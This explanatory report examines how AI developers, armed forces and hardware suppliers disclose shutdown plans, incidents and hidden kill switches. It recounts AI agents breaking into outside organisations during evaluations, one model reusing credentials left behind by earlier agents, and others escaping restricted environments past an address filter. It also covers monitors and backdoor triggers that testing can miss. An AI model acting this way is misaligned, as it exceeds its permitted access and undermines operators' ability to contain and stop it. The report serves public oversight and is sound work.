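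The index also covers the user's control over an agent, but not the developer's. Pressing "stop" in a chat window ends only one task, and a user manual would not cover a clean-up like OpenAI's in July.

### How the public learned of incidents in 2026

Developers have been most open about incidents, though several of the disclosures came late. OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, a day after tracing the attack to its own agents. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

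Anthropic made a similar admission nine days later. Three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Inc. Russia lists Meta among the companies with similar cases.

OpenAI also reported that on 20 September a model in a restricted training environment got past the filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites over the summer.

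| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | By late September | Late September, from OpenAI |
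| OpenAI's model escapes a training environment | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

The Hugging Face case is the only one in which the victim spoke first. OpenAI took a long time to discover the problem, then announced it quickly. TAG24's *OpenAI model goes rogue during test* points out that OpenAI's account suggests it did not detect the breach early enough to warn Hugging Face. Because a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, better monitoring would have helped Hugging Face more in July than any promise of openness.

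It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have come forward if Hugging Face had kept quiet. By 20 July the break-in was public and people were looking for the culprit, so silence would have been risky. The September escape is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to disclose, because the company reported it within about five days and no outside victim had complained. Anthropic's disclosure falls between these two as evidence of willingness. Anadolu's account mentions no public accusation from any of the three organisations before Anthropic published, but OpenAI had already made such admissions less unusual and given every developer a reason to search its own records.

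TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September case. A headline is weak evidence, and OpenAI did stop the affected run, presumably by some other means. An operator that published its test record would report this kind of failure.

Developers have not always treated such events as emergencies. TAG24 reports that in April Anthropic's Mythos model, which was being tested in a supposedly isolated environment, emailed one of the company's safety researchers to say it was on the internet. In March, developers affiliated with Alibaba found a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission. Neither incident involved a break-in at another company, but both would have been useful warnings to anyone designing an isolated test that spring.

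Some observers praised the frankness of OpenAI's July statement. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked the company for its cooperation but argued that no firm working in secret would solve AI safety. David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group opposed to the race to build such systems, said people should not celebrate a company for reporting a danger it had created. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to press descriptions of models "going rogue". OpenAI had directed the models to score well on a hacking test and given them the tools to do it, and she thought the language hid a faulty set-up. Her objection is a good argument for detailed disclosure, because outsiders can choose between these readings only if they know what the operator told the agents to do and which barriers it had put up.

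AI developers are closer to a norm of reporting incidents than of publishing plans. At least three of the leading American developers have now acknowledged cases in which their models attacked real systems, and OpenAI has done so repeatedly. There is weaker evidence that developers expect such reports from one another. Most of the criticism in July was about the failure itself, and nobody has yet had the chance to criticise a developer for keeping quiet, since hidden incidents do not appear in any table. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor guide to how many incidents the companies have kept to themselves.

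### Why companies publish so little about their plans

Companies give few reasons for withholding their plans, but the likely ones are security, liability and competition. The security argument has some merit. A published plan that lists which connections staff will cut, and in what order, could help an intruder keep one open. It could also help a model, since developers train models on public text. In July, some of OpenAI's agents got back in with keys that earlier agents had left behind, and a list of the places responders would search could have helped them.

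That security argument covers only the mechanism and the credentials. A company could still publish who has authority to order a halt, what kinds of behaviour oblige them to order one, how quickly they aim to act, and how the last drill went. OpenAI has already released part of this, including its target times for responding to an alert, without having to reveal a password or a network route. Google and Meta would not confirm that a plan exists, which security cannot explain.

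Liability explains more of this reticence. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law, told reporters that companies have legal as well as competitive reasons to say little. According to Inc. Russia's report of her view, customers or others may sue a company for deceptive advertising if it breaks a very specific public commitment. A lawyer would therefore advise a company to describe its safeguards in general terms. Describing a past stoppage carries less risk because the company promises nothing. This may be why OpenAI could write at length about what happened in July and still have no formal plan that Guidelight could find.

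The liability problem has partial remedies. A company can state a target and report how often it meets it, rather than guarantee a result. It can also explain in advance when staff may depart from the plan. Neither step would prevent every lawsuit, but a legislature could reduce the risk further by protecting companies that publish a plan in good faith. Without such protection, a careful company that publishes a specific plan faces more legal risk than one that stays vague.

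Competition is a strong argument against promising unconditionally to pause, but a much weaker one against disclosing a stop plan. A developer that halts its research alone may lose ground to rivals, which is why several have made their pledges depend on what others do. A developer that explains how it would take a model offline gives up nothing until it has to do so. It may worry that customers will buy from a rival that never mentions outages, but a hospital or a bank has to prepare for an interruption whether or not its supplier discusses one, and could prepare better if it had some idea of the conditions under which the model might be taken offline.

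Publication also benefits people other than customers. OpenAI said in July that it was sharing early findings so that defenders could understand the attack and judge what current models can do. If Anthropic had discovered and published its misconfigured evaluations in April, OpenAI would have had a concrete warning about isolated hacking tests about three months before its own went wrong.

A published plan would also let outsiders judge a company's conduct afterwards. When OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, nobody outside the company could tell whether they had broken a rule or followed a bad one. Had the rule been public, critics would have known whether to ask for better discipline or a better rule. Adler also argues that a company needs to settle permissions and the threshold for a shutdown before an emergency. Having to publish them would expose any that it had left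 undecided.

The US government has begun to ask for plans and reports but does not require either. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want each company to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. They also want each company to check that its shutdown mechanisms work before it restarts agents. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the agencies' term for the most advanced AI.

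The agencies also gave developers a common definition of what to report, which they had lacked. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions caused by an attacker who has slipped the agent malicious instructions. The definition also adds a "near-miss" category for events that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming an incident. On a plain reading, OpenAI's agents had caused a control incident by 7 July, when they had already taken over an internal software store. A report to the government that week would have come before the attack on Hugging Face began.

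The practices call for companies to share such details voluntarily with NIST and the National Security Agency, and to tell the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. Each company decides what is appropriate. If several developers start reporting near-misses on these terms, a competitor that reports none will have to explain whether it prevented them, avoided them by luck, or chose not to disclose them.

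## What do armed forces reveal about how they would stop autonomous weapons?

Armed forces say publicly that somebody must be able to stop an autonomous weapon, but they publish very little about how anyone would do it or how often it works. The United States has released detailed rules for designing and testing such weapons. In papers for UN talks, China and Russia have described the kind of human control they favour. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether a particular weapon would stop when ordered to.

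The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person using it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Anyone who sees an attack going wrong therefore needs a way to call it off after launch, but in a war the enemy will try to block the radio signal that carries the order.

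### What the US directive requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a deadline that passed in early September. News coverage has not mentioned a reissued directive, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have an unreleased newer one. The directive is only department policy, but a bill introduced by Senator Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements by law.

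Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This is useful because a weapon that has lost its radio link can't get operator input, so it must break off. However, the weapon has to detect when it has exceeded those limits. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier within the intended time and area, it may continue the attack.

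A person needs a separate way to intervene. The directive calls for "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Where a weapon uses AI, the department must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Neither clause establishes whether an operator can still do this after launch. A sailor can switch off a ship's automatic gun during a battle, but a missile in flight may have no receiver for a shutdown order.

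The directive is more specific about operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which by definition let an operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Its broader definition of an autonomous weapon does not require this override, so a weapon without one could in principle be approved. Three senior officials would normally have to approve it before development, and three before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also does not describe a safe state for a weapon that has been stopped, such as where a drone should go if it breaks off an attack with explosives still on board.

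The directive requires realistic trials, including against an enemy who adapts, and tests of whether the weapon can withstand cyberattack. Any change to the weapon after its first operational tests requires new checks "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". Officials must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. But the directive requires retesting only in response to changes, not at regular intervals, so a unit could keep a drone for three years with the same software and comply without testing its stop function again. The directive also sets no maximum delay between an order to stop and the halt, and no acceptable failure rate. It is not publicly known how often American units test the stop functions of weapons already in service.

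### What the Pentagon keeps back

The table sorts the American material by the five things an operator might publish or withhold.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A general duty to provide for deactivation | A full list of weapons that an operator can halt after launch |
| Mechanism | Design principles, such as protection against tampering | Signal routes, and what each weapon does when its link fails |
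| Credentials | Nothing | Codes and keys |
| Authority | The officials who approve a weapon | Who may halt a whole class of weapons after a fault |
| Test record | The duty to test | Results and frequency |

Manufacturers' advertising reveals a little about whether operators have a way to stop these weapons. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described tighter control, in which the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. By that account, the drone can do more on its own than its users allow, so an outsider who examined it would learn what it can do but not what a commander permits.

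The Pentagon has also withheld rules that would help answer this question. It revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 and did not release the new edition, although the document is unclassified, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. The operator's main remaining power in such a system is to stop the action, so it matters who holds that power and how long they have to use it.

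A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance covers only AI, and some autonomous weapons don't use it.

The June memorandum is much clearer about who must not be able to shut a system down. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A supplier that hosts a model can normally disable it, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models later that month showed. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules on military AI may be secret.

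A well-designed stop doesn't help if nobody notices the fault. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the ten, out of more than 300 projects, included weapons and other tools, some at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The public learned of it because a congressional auditor asked, and the Pentagon probably would not have volunteered it.

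### The Political Declaration

The United States also asked other governments to accept similar principles when it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding, in February 2023. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, quotes the first version, under which states should design military AI so that they can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This wording closely followed that of the Pentagon's directive.

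The final text, from November 2023, is weaker. It calls for appropriate safeguards against failure and mentions deactivation only as an example of how a state might respond. A government could endorse it and still field a weapon that nobody can switch off, if it considered its other safeguards sufficient.

Forty-five countries had joined the effort by mid-November 2023. China was not among them, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The U.S. State Department's list (2023) includes Britain, South Korea and Türkiye, but not Russia or Israel. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

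The declaration has no verification system. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the text, in which endorsers state that they "believe" states should implement its measures. Joint Base San Antonio's summary of those measures includes rigorous testing throughout a system's life, but no inspector checks whether the tests take place, and no state has to report the results. The endorsers also agreed to share good practice and set up working groups. This might help allies compare how they test a stop function, but it gives them no information about Chinese or Russian weapons.

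### What China, Russia and Türkiye have said

China defines the weapons that states should ban partly by whether people can stop them. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that nobody could terminate them once they had started. A second Chinese paper, in 2022, classed autonomous weapons with those features as unacceptable. It considered autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

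How demanding China's five-feature list is depends largely on how states apply it. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a designer could escape the ban by adding an off switch, even one that fails under jamming. China's papers set out a principle but do not explain how any particular Chinese weapon stops or how often Chinese forces test that function.

Russia has said at the same talks that a human operator, or a higher-level control system, should be able to change how such a weapon operates, up to deactivating it completely. It wants each state to choose its own methods of control and argues that direct control by a person is only one option. The reference to a higher-level system could mean that one machine would be used to stop another.

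China, Russia and the United States all accept some form of deactivation in principle, but this general promise reveals little about what any of them would do. One Russian weapon, as described, is hard to reconcile with that principle. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a loitering munition that searches an area for a target and then crashes into it. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack a target with no operator, even where radio control is impossible. If so, nobody could call off an attack by radio there. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its description needs independent confirmation.

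Türkiye endorsed the Political Declaration, and the Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2 strike drone. STM says a human operator fully carries out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 UN report discussed the drone's use against retreating forces in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had attacked without a data link to its operator, which STM disputes. Türkiye's endorsement does not help settle the dispute, because the declaration gives nobody the right to examine the drone or its logs. Anews notes more generally that public information does not always show how involved humans were in a particular attack.

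### The UN talks

Government experts have met since 2016 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. China and Russia submitted their proposals on deactivation to these talks. Other proposals, including some from the United States and its allies, would use deactivation to limit how long a weapon operates, with munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. States already use this method for some land mines.

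A timer works without a radio link, but the weapon remains dangerous until the time runs out. An operator's command can end a mistaken attack immediately if it reaches the weapon. A cautious rule would require both wherever the weapon can carry a receiver, and would specify what the weapon must do if contact fails.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be legally binding. The conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November, gave them a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

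About 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Brazil and six other countries had called for formal negotiations on a binding instrument but could not get agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nonetheless called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

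The general laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty yet specifically requires states to be able to deactivate them. Anews reports that procedural disagreements prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention. Since the members could not agree to discuss compliance with existing rules, they are unlikely to accept inspections of a new stop function soon.

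### Two drones that lost their links

Two American aircraft accidents show how a stop can fail once contact is lost. Crews flew both aircraft remotely, and neither aircraft was choosing its own targets. But both depended on the sort of fallback that an autonomous weapon needs. If the aircraft loses its control link, it follows a plan stored on board, such as flying back to a set point.

In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone was heading out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed American aircraft shot it down over a remote part of the north. Later accounts add that the drone's operators regained contact after the missile hit and flew the damaged drone into a mountain. Both the remote command and the return function had failed to keep the drone inside Afghanistan, so the missile was the only reliable way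 left to stop it. The Air Force announced the loss soon afterwards but did not explain why the drone had failed to turn back.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost its link with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter on a test flight from a base in Maryland. The helicopter flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control through another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link procedure, and grounded its other Fire Scouts while it looked for the cause. The public learned of the flight about three weeks later, through newspaper reports that the Navy confirmed.

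The Navy's explanation was more useful than the Air Force's announcement because it identified the function that had failed. It did so without revealing the faulty code or the signal that restored control. Other operators of unmanned aircraft could learn from it to test the return procedure as carefully as the radio link.

Today's directive would apply to only one of these aircraft. It covers armed platforms that crews operate remotely, such as the Reaper, but excludes unarmed ones, and the Fire Scout carried no weapons. Other safety rules apply to unarmed aircraft, so anyone who relied on the directive alone to learn how American forces stop their robots would miss the Fire Scout, whose fault the Navy described most clearly.

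### The military case for secrecy

Armed forces have a stronger reason than AI companies to hide how a stop works, because an enemy is actively looking for a way to use it. If an enemy knows that a drone turns for home when it loses contact, jamming the control signal with noise is enough to end its mission. An enemy could also spoof signals, either by trying to imitate the stop command if its format were known, or by feeding the drone a false position so that it returned to the wrong place. Engineers who recover a crashed drone may find its stored route or cryptographic keys. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure and requires designers to guard against tampering.

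Engineers can also make a weapon less dependent on its radio link, but this may make it harder for the operator to stop. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones whose operators chose the groups of targets. Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their course, pick out targets and explode on impact even after losing the radio signal. Jamming is less effective against such a drone, but an operator who changes their mind is also less able to stop it. Information about how a weapon behaves after it loses contact is therefore very valuable to an enemy, and it matters just as much to civilians nearby and to any neighbouring country the weapon might fly into. Governments are unlikely to publish this information for each weapon during a war, and it would be hard to argue that they should.

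A government could still say whether operators can call off a given class of weapon after launch, and which office can ground the whole class when a fault appears. After fixing a fault, it could disclose which function had failed, as the Navy did in 2010. Test results are riskier to publish, because an enemy could use a poor result for one type of drone to decide which to attack first. Publishing a combined result for several types a year late would reduce that risk, but the public would not learn which type performed worst.

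Test frequency would be the easiest fact to release. Announcing that an army's units test the stop function every 90 days would give little help to anyone trying to jam or spoof the weapon. Outsiders do not know how often American, Chinese, Russian or Turkish forces test the stop functions of their autonomous weapons, or whether they follow a schedule.

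## Can a buyer know whether an imported chip, robot or AI service has a hidden kill switch?

Governments that don't disclose how their own weapons can be shut down also buy chips, software and aircraft from abroad, and they worry that sellers have hidden kill switches in them. A buyer can sometimes find a hidden kill switch but can almost never prove that a product doesn't have one. A single undocumented program in a robot's memory may be enough to show that someone else can control it. To rule out such control, an inspector would have to understand every chip and every line of software, and repeat the work after each update.

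### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Testing is of limited help because a hidden kill switch can stay dormant until it receives the right signal. If that signal is a 128-bit code, a common length for a cryptographic key, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, and a tester trying a billion per second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. A product could therefore pass every ordinary test and still have a remote disable function.

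A seller may not need a dedicated switch. Many products accept updates from their maker, who could send one that stops the product. An inspector would not find the harmful update, because nobody has written it yet. Some programs regularly check with a server that the customer has a valid licence, and stop working if the check fails or gets no response. The supplier of a hosted AI service can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Buyers want most of these features; updates, for example, let the maker repair security faults. Asking what a supplier could do to a product by any route is therefore more useful than asking whether it contains a "kill switch".

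The American F-35 fighter shows that buyers can depend on a supplier even when no kill switch has been proven. In March 2025, after Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine, some European politicians and commentators asked whether the United States could turn off the F-35s it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch, and apparently no buyer has published an inspection that would settle the matter. But nobody disputes that buyers need American software updates, spare parts from a shared pool, and data files that help the aircraft's sensors recognise enemy radars. An air force cut off from all three could still fly at first, but it would have fewer working aircraft as parts ran out, and those aircraft would be worse at recognising new threats.

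### What Anthropic could do to a model the Pentagon was running

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract that the Pentagon insisted should allow every lawful use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

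The technical allegation comes from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government suggested in a court filing that Anthropic might act if it felt the armed forces were crossing its "red lines", as quoted in The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

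AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* describes a sworn declaration about a model the Pentagon had already installed. It was made by Ramasamy, who set up Anthropic's team for national-security customers. He stated that a contractor runs Claude on an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, and that Anthropic has no remote kill switch there and cannot push unauthorised updates. The company repeated the denial in an appeal brief in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

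According to the District Court's order, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software but has to train a new model to replace it. The company also can't see what military users type. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term that the company had no technical means to enforce.

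A supplier's sworn denial is usually weak evidence, but Anthropic's is stronger than most because the government did not rebut its evidence, even though the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and had strong reason to expose a backdoor. By August, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test its security and its answers to prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests. They can reveal a model that refuses military tasks or does them badly, but testers can't try every possible prompt, so a model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains some rare phrase might pass. The court found nothing in the government's record to suggest that Claude had such a trigger, but nobody has proved that Claude or its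 competitors lack one.

A supplier can also limit a model openly. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude, made for the general public, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to remove the obstacle. To the user, such a refusal may look much like a partial shutdown.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the District Court set aside a designation made under a law about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court applied a law that covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation whatever the motive. Anthropic asked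 for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The appeals court's reasoning rests on a fear about Claude's design rather than remote access. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). An air gap doesn't protect against that, because the Pentagon must eventually either accept a new model, with whatever restrictions its maker has trained into it, or keep using an ageing one.

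National Law Review warns that the government could now treat ordinary commercial features as supply-chain risks, such as a subscription service's ability to cut off a customer who hasn't paid or a developer's ability to send updates. Many suppliers do have such abilities, though excluding suppliers on that basis may be too broad a rule. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive acts. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or alter access creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

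### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chips

There is much less evidence about the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In summer 2025, after the US government lifted its restrictions on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the concern as "tracking and positioning". The Chinese regulator also claimed, in a statement quoted in a news report that aggregoctt reposted, that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. In the quoted statement, the regulator didn't name the experts or describe any test of a chip.

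Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese. He distinguished a hardware switch that the customer cannot remove from optional software for monitoring, fault reporting and patching that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent. The statement has some weight, because Nvidia would lose a lot of business if somebody found a switch after such a flat denial. But Reber offered no inspection results, and he praised independent validation in general without inviting anyone to validate the H20.

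Neither the regulator's statement nor Nvidia's reply is based on a published inspection, and a conclusive one would be hard to carry out. A Chinese laboratory could study the chip's software and watch for unexplained attempts to contact the outside world. It could also take sample chips apart, layer by layer, and compare the circuits with Nvidia's description of them. But a modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, and a few malicious circuits could look like ordinary circuits for managing power or loading software. Dismantling a chip also destroys it, and the result is weak evidence about the other chips in the shipment. Neither China nor Nvidia has shown whether the H20 can be shut down remotely, but the accuser should normally have to produce evidence first.

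American politicians had given China some reason to ask about kill switches. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and making some unable to start up, to stop smuggling into China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Nvidia therefore addressed its statement partly to Washington, and argued that built-in controls would help hackers.

A location check reveals roughly where a chip is but does not stop it from working. In one kind, a server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A start-up restriction, by contrast, is a remote disable if someone other than the owner grants permission for the chip to run. For example, some researchers have suggested chips that would run only with a valid licence as a tool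 for agreements between states.

A proposal to add such controls is weak evidence that existing chips lack them, since legislators would have less reason to demand a function that Nvidia had already built in. If the proposal became law, Chinese buyers would at least know from the law that the function exists, but they would still have to find out whether it could do more than the law required.

### Remote access in Unitree's robots

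By contrast, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre did find an undocumented means of control in a Chinese robot, the Go1 robot dog made by Unitree Robotics. A program that starts with the robot can open a tunnel, a private connection that reaches devices behind a firewall. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal notice of the problem, describes a backdoor that gives the manufacturer, or anyone with the right key, complete control of the robot. Whoever held the key could therefore stop a Go1 or make it walk. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, the tunnel service's data listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some point, but only two were still active.

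Unitree called this a vulnerability rather than a backdoor. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a key held by an outside cloud company. It said the tunnel was there to let users operate their robots remotely, and that the Go1 stays offline unless its owner connects it. It also denied hiding anything, saying that owners could log in with the default password and see the files, and that a service agreement on its website mentioned the risks.

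AHA! says none of the documentation supplied with the robot disclosed the tunnel. Both accounts may be true. An owner could find the program by searching the robot's computer, but most buyers don't. Even by Unitree's account, it had not plainly told customers that someone else could take control of the robot.

Makris and Finisterre showed what the tunnel could do by trying it on each other's robots, but their inspection couldn't establish why it was there. Makris said that it might be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming", according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it intentional, but his quoted statement includes no further evidence of intent. Intent matters when deciding whether to trust Unitree again, but it matters less for the safety of people near the robot, because a backdoor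 works equally well whether or not it was deliberate.

The researchers first reported their suspicions to Unitree in December 2023. Unitree said it changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut down the tunnel service five days later. Changing the key did not remove the program from robots already sold. AHA! warned that Unitree could reopen the channel by issuing a new key, and advised owners to disable the program themselves.

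Unitree also said that its newer robots used a more secure design. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined one of them, the G1 humanoid. In a ten-minute recording, the robot sent details of its battery, joints and running programs to outside servers every 300 seconds. The researchers described the robot as a covert surveillance node, but their evidence is narrower than that, as they could not confirm that any sound or pictures had left it. Unitree says that its connected robots send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw, update imminent*. Much of what the researchers recorded could count as "health status", although a buyer might not expect that to include a list of the robot's software.

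The update channel matters more for a kill switch than these reports do. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) identifies a single program on the G1 that both manages updates and receives commands. Unitree could presumably use it to stop a robot, even if nobody at the company has written a command for that purpose. Outsiders might be able to use the same route. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's updates and that the robots would trust the altered versions. The weakness appeared to affect all Unitree products as of February 2026. None of these findings shows that Unitree has ever stopped a customer's robot.

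### What a buyer can check

Reading the source code is the most thorough check on software. A reviewer who read the Go1's start-up files would probably have noticed the tunnel quickly. But the reviewer has to know that the product runs the code the seller supplied. The best way to be sure is to build the software from that code and install it, which many sellers won't allow. On the Go2, the Go1's successor, anyone with physical access can rewrite the storage, and *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) concludes that a legitimate owner can't verify the state of the robot's software. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that some makers don't publish security documentation for an outsider to compare with the product. Source review also misses circuits inside the chips and any update the maker sends later. It is weaker still for an AI model, because nobody can read the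 weights the way they read a program.

Traffic monitoring requires less cooperation from the seller. The buyer records every connection the product makes and asks the seller to explain each one. This can expose a tunnel or regular reports to a foreign server. However, encryption may hide the contents, and a shutdown command that nobody has sent leaves no trace. The ten-minute session with the G1 could have captured only two or three of the robot's scheduled reports, and would probably have missed anything it sends once a day. A monitor on the office network would also miss a signal that arrived by mobile data, satellite or Bluetooth.

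Running a product in isolation gives better protection against a remote command, because the command can't reach it. The buyer disconnects the product, blocks its radios and runs it for longer than any licence period. Setting its clock forward may also reveal a timer. This test shows what stops working without the supplier, which is useful to know even if the supplier is honest. It can't rule out a kill switch already inside the product that is triggered by a certain date or an unusual input, and somebody may still bring in a harmful update on a memory stick. An isolated product also misses security fixes unless the buyer installs them by hand. A hosted AI service can't run in isolation, so a buyer who needs this protection has to obtain a copy of the model, as the Pentagon did.

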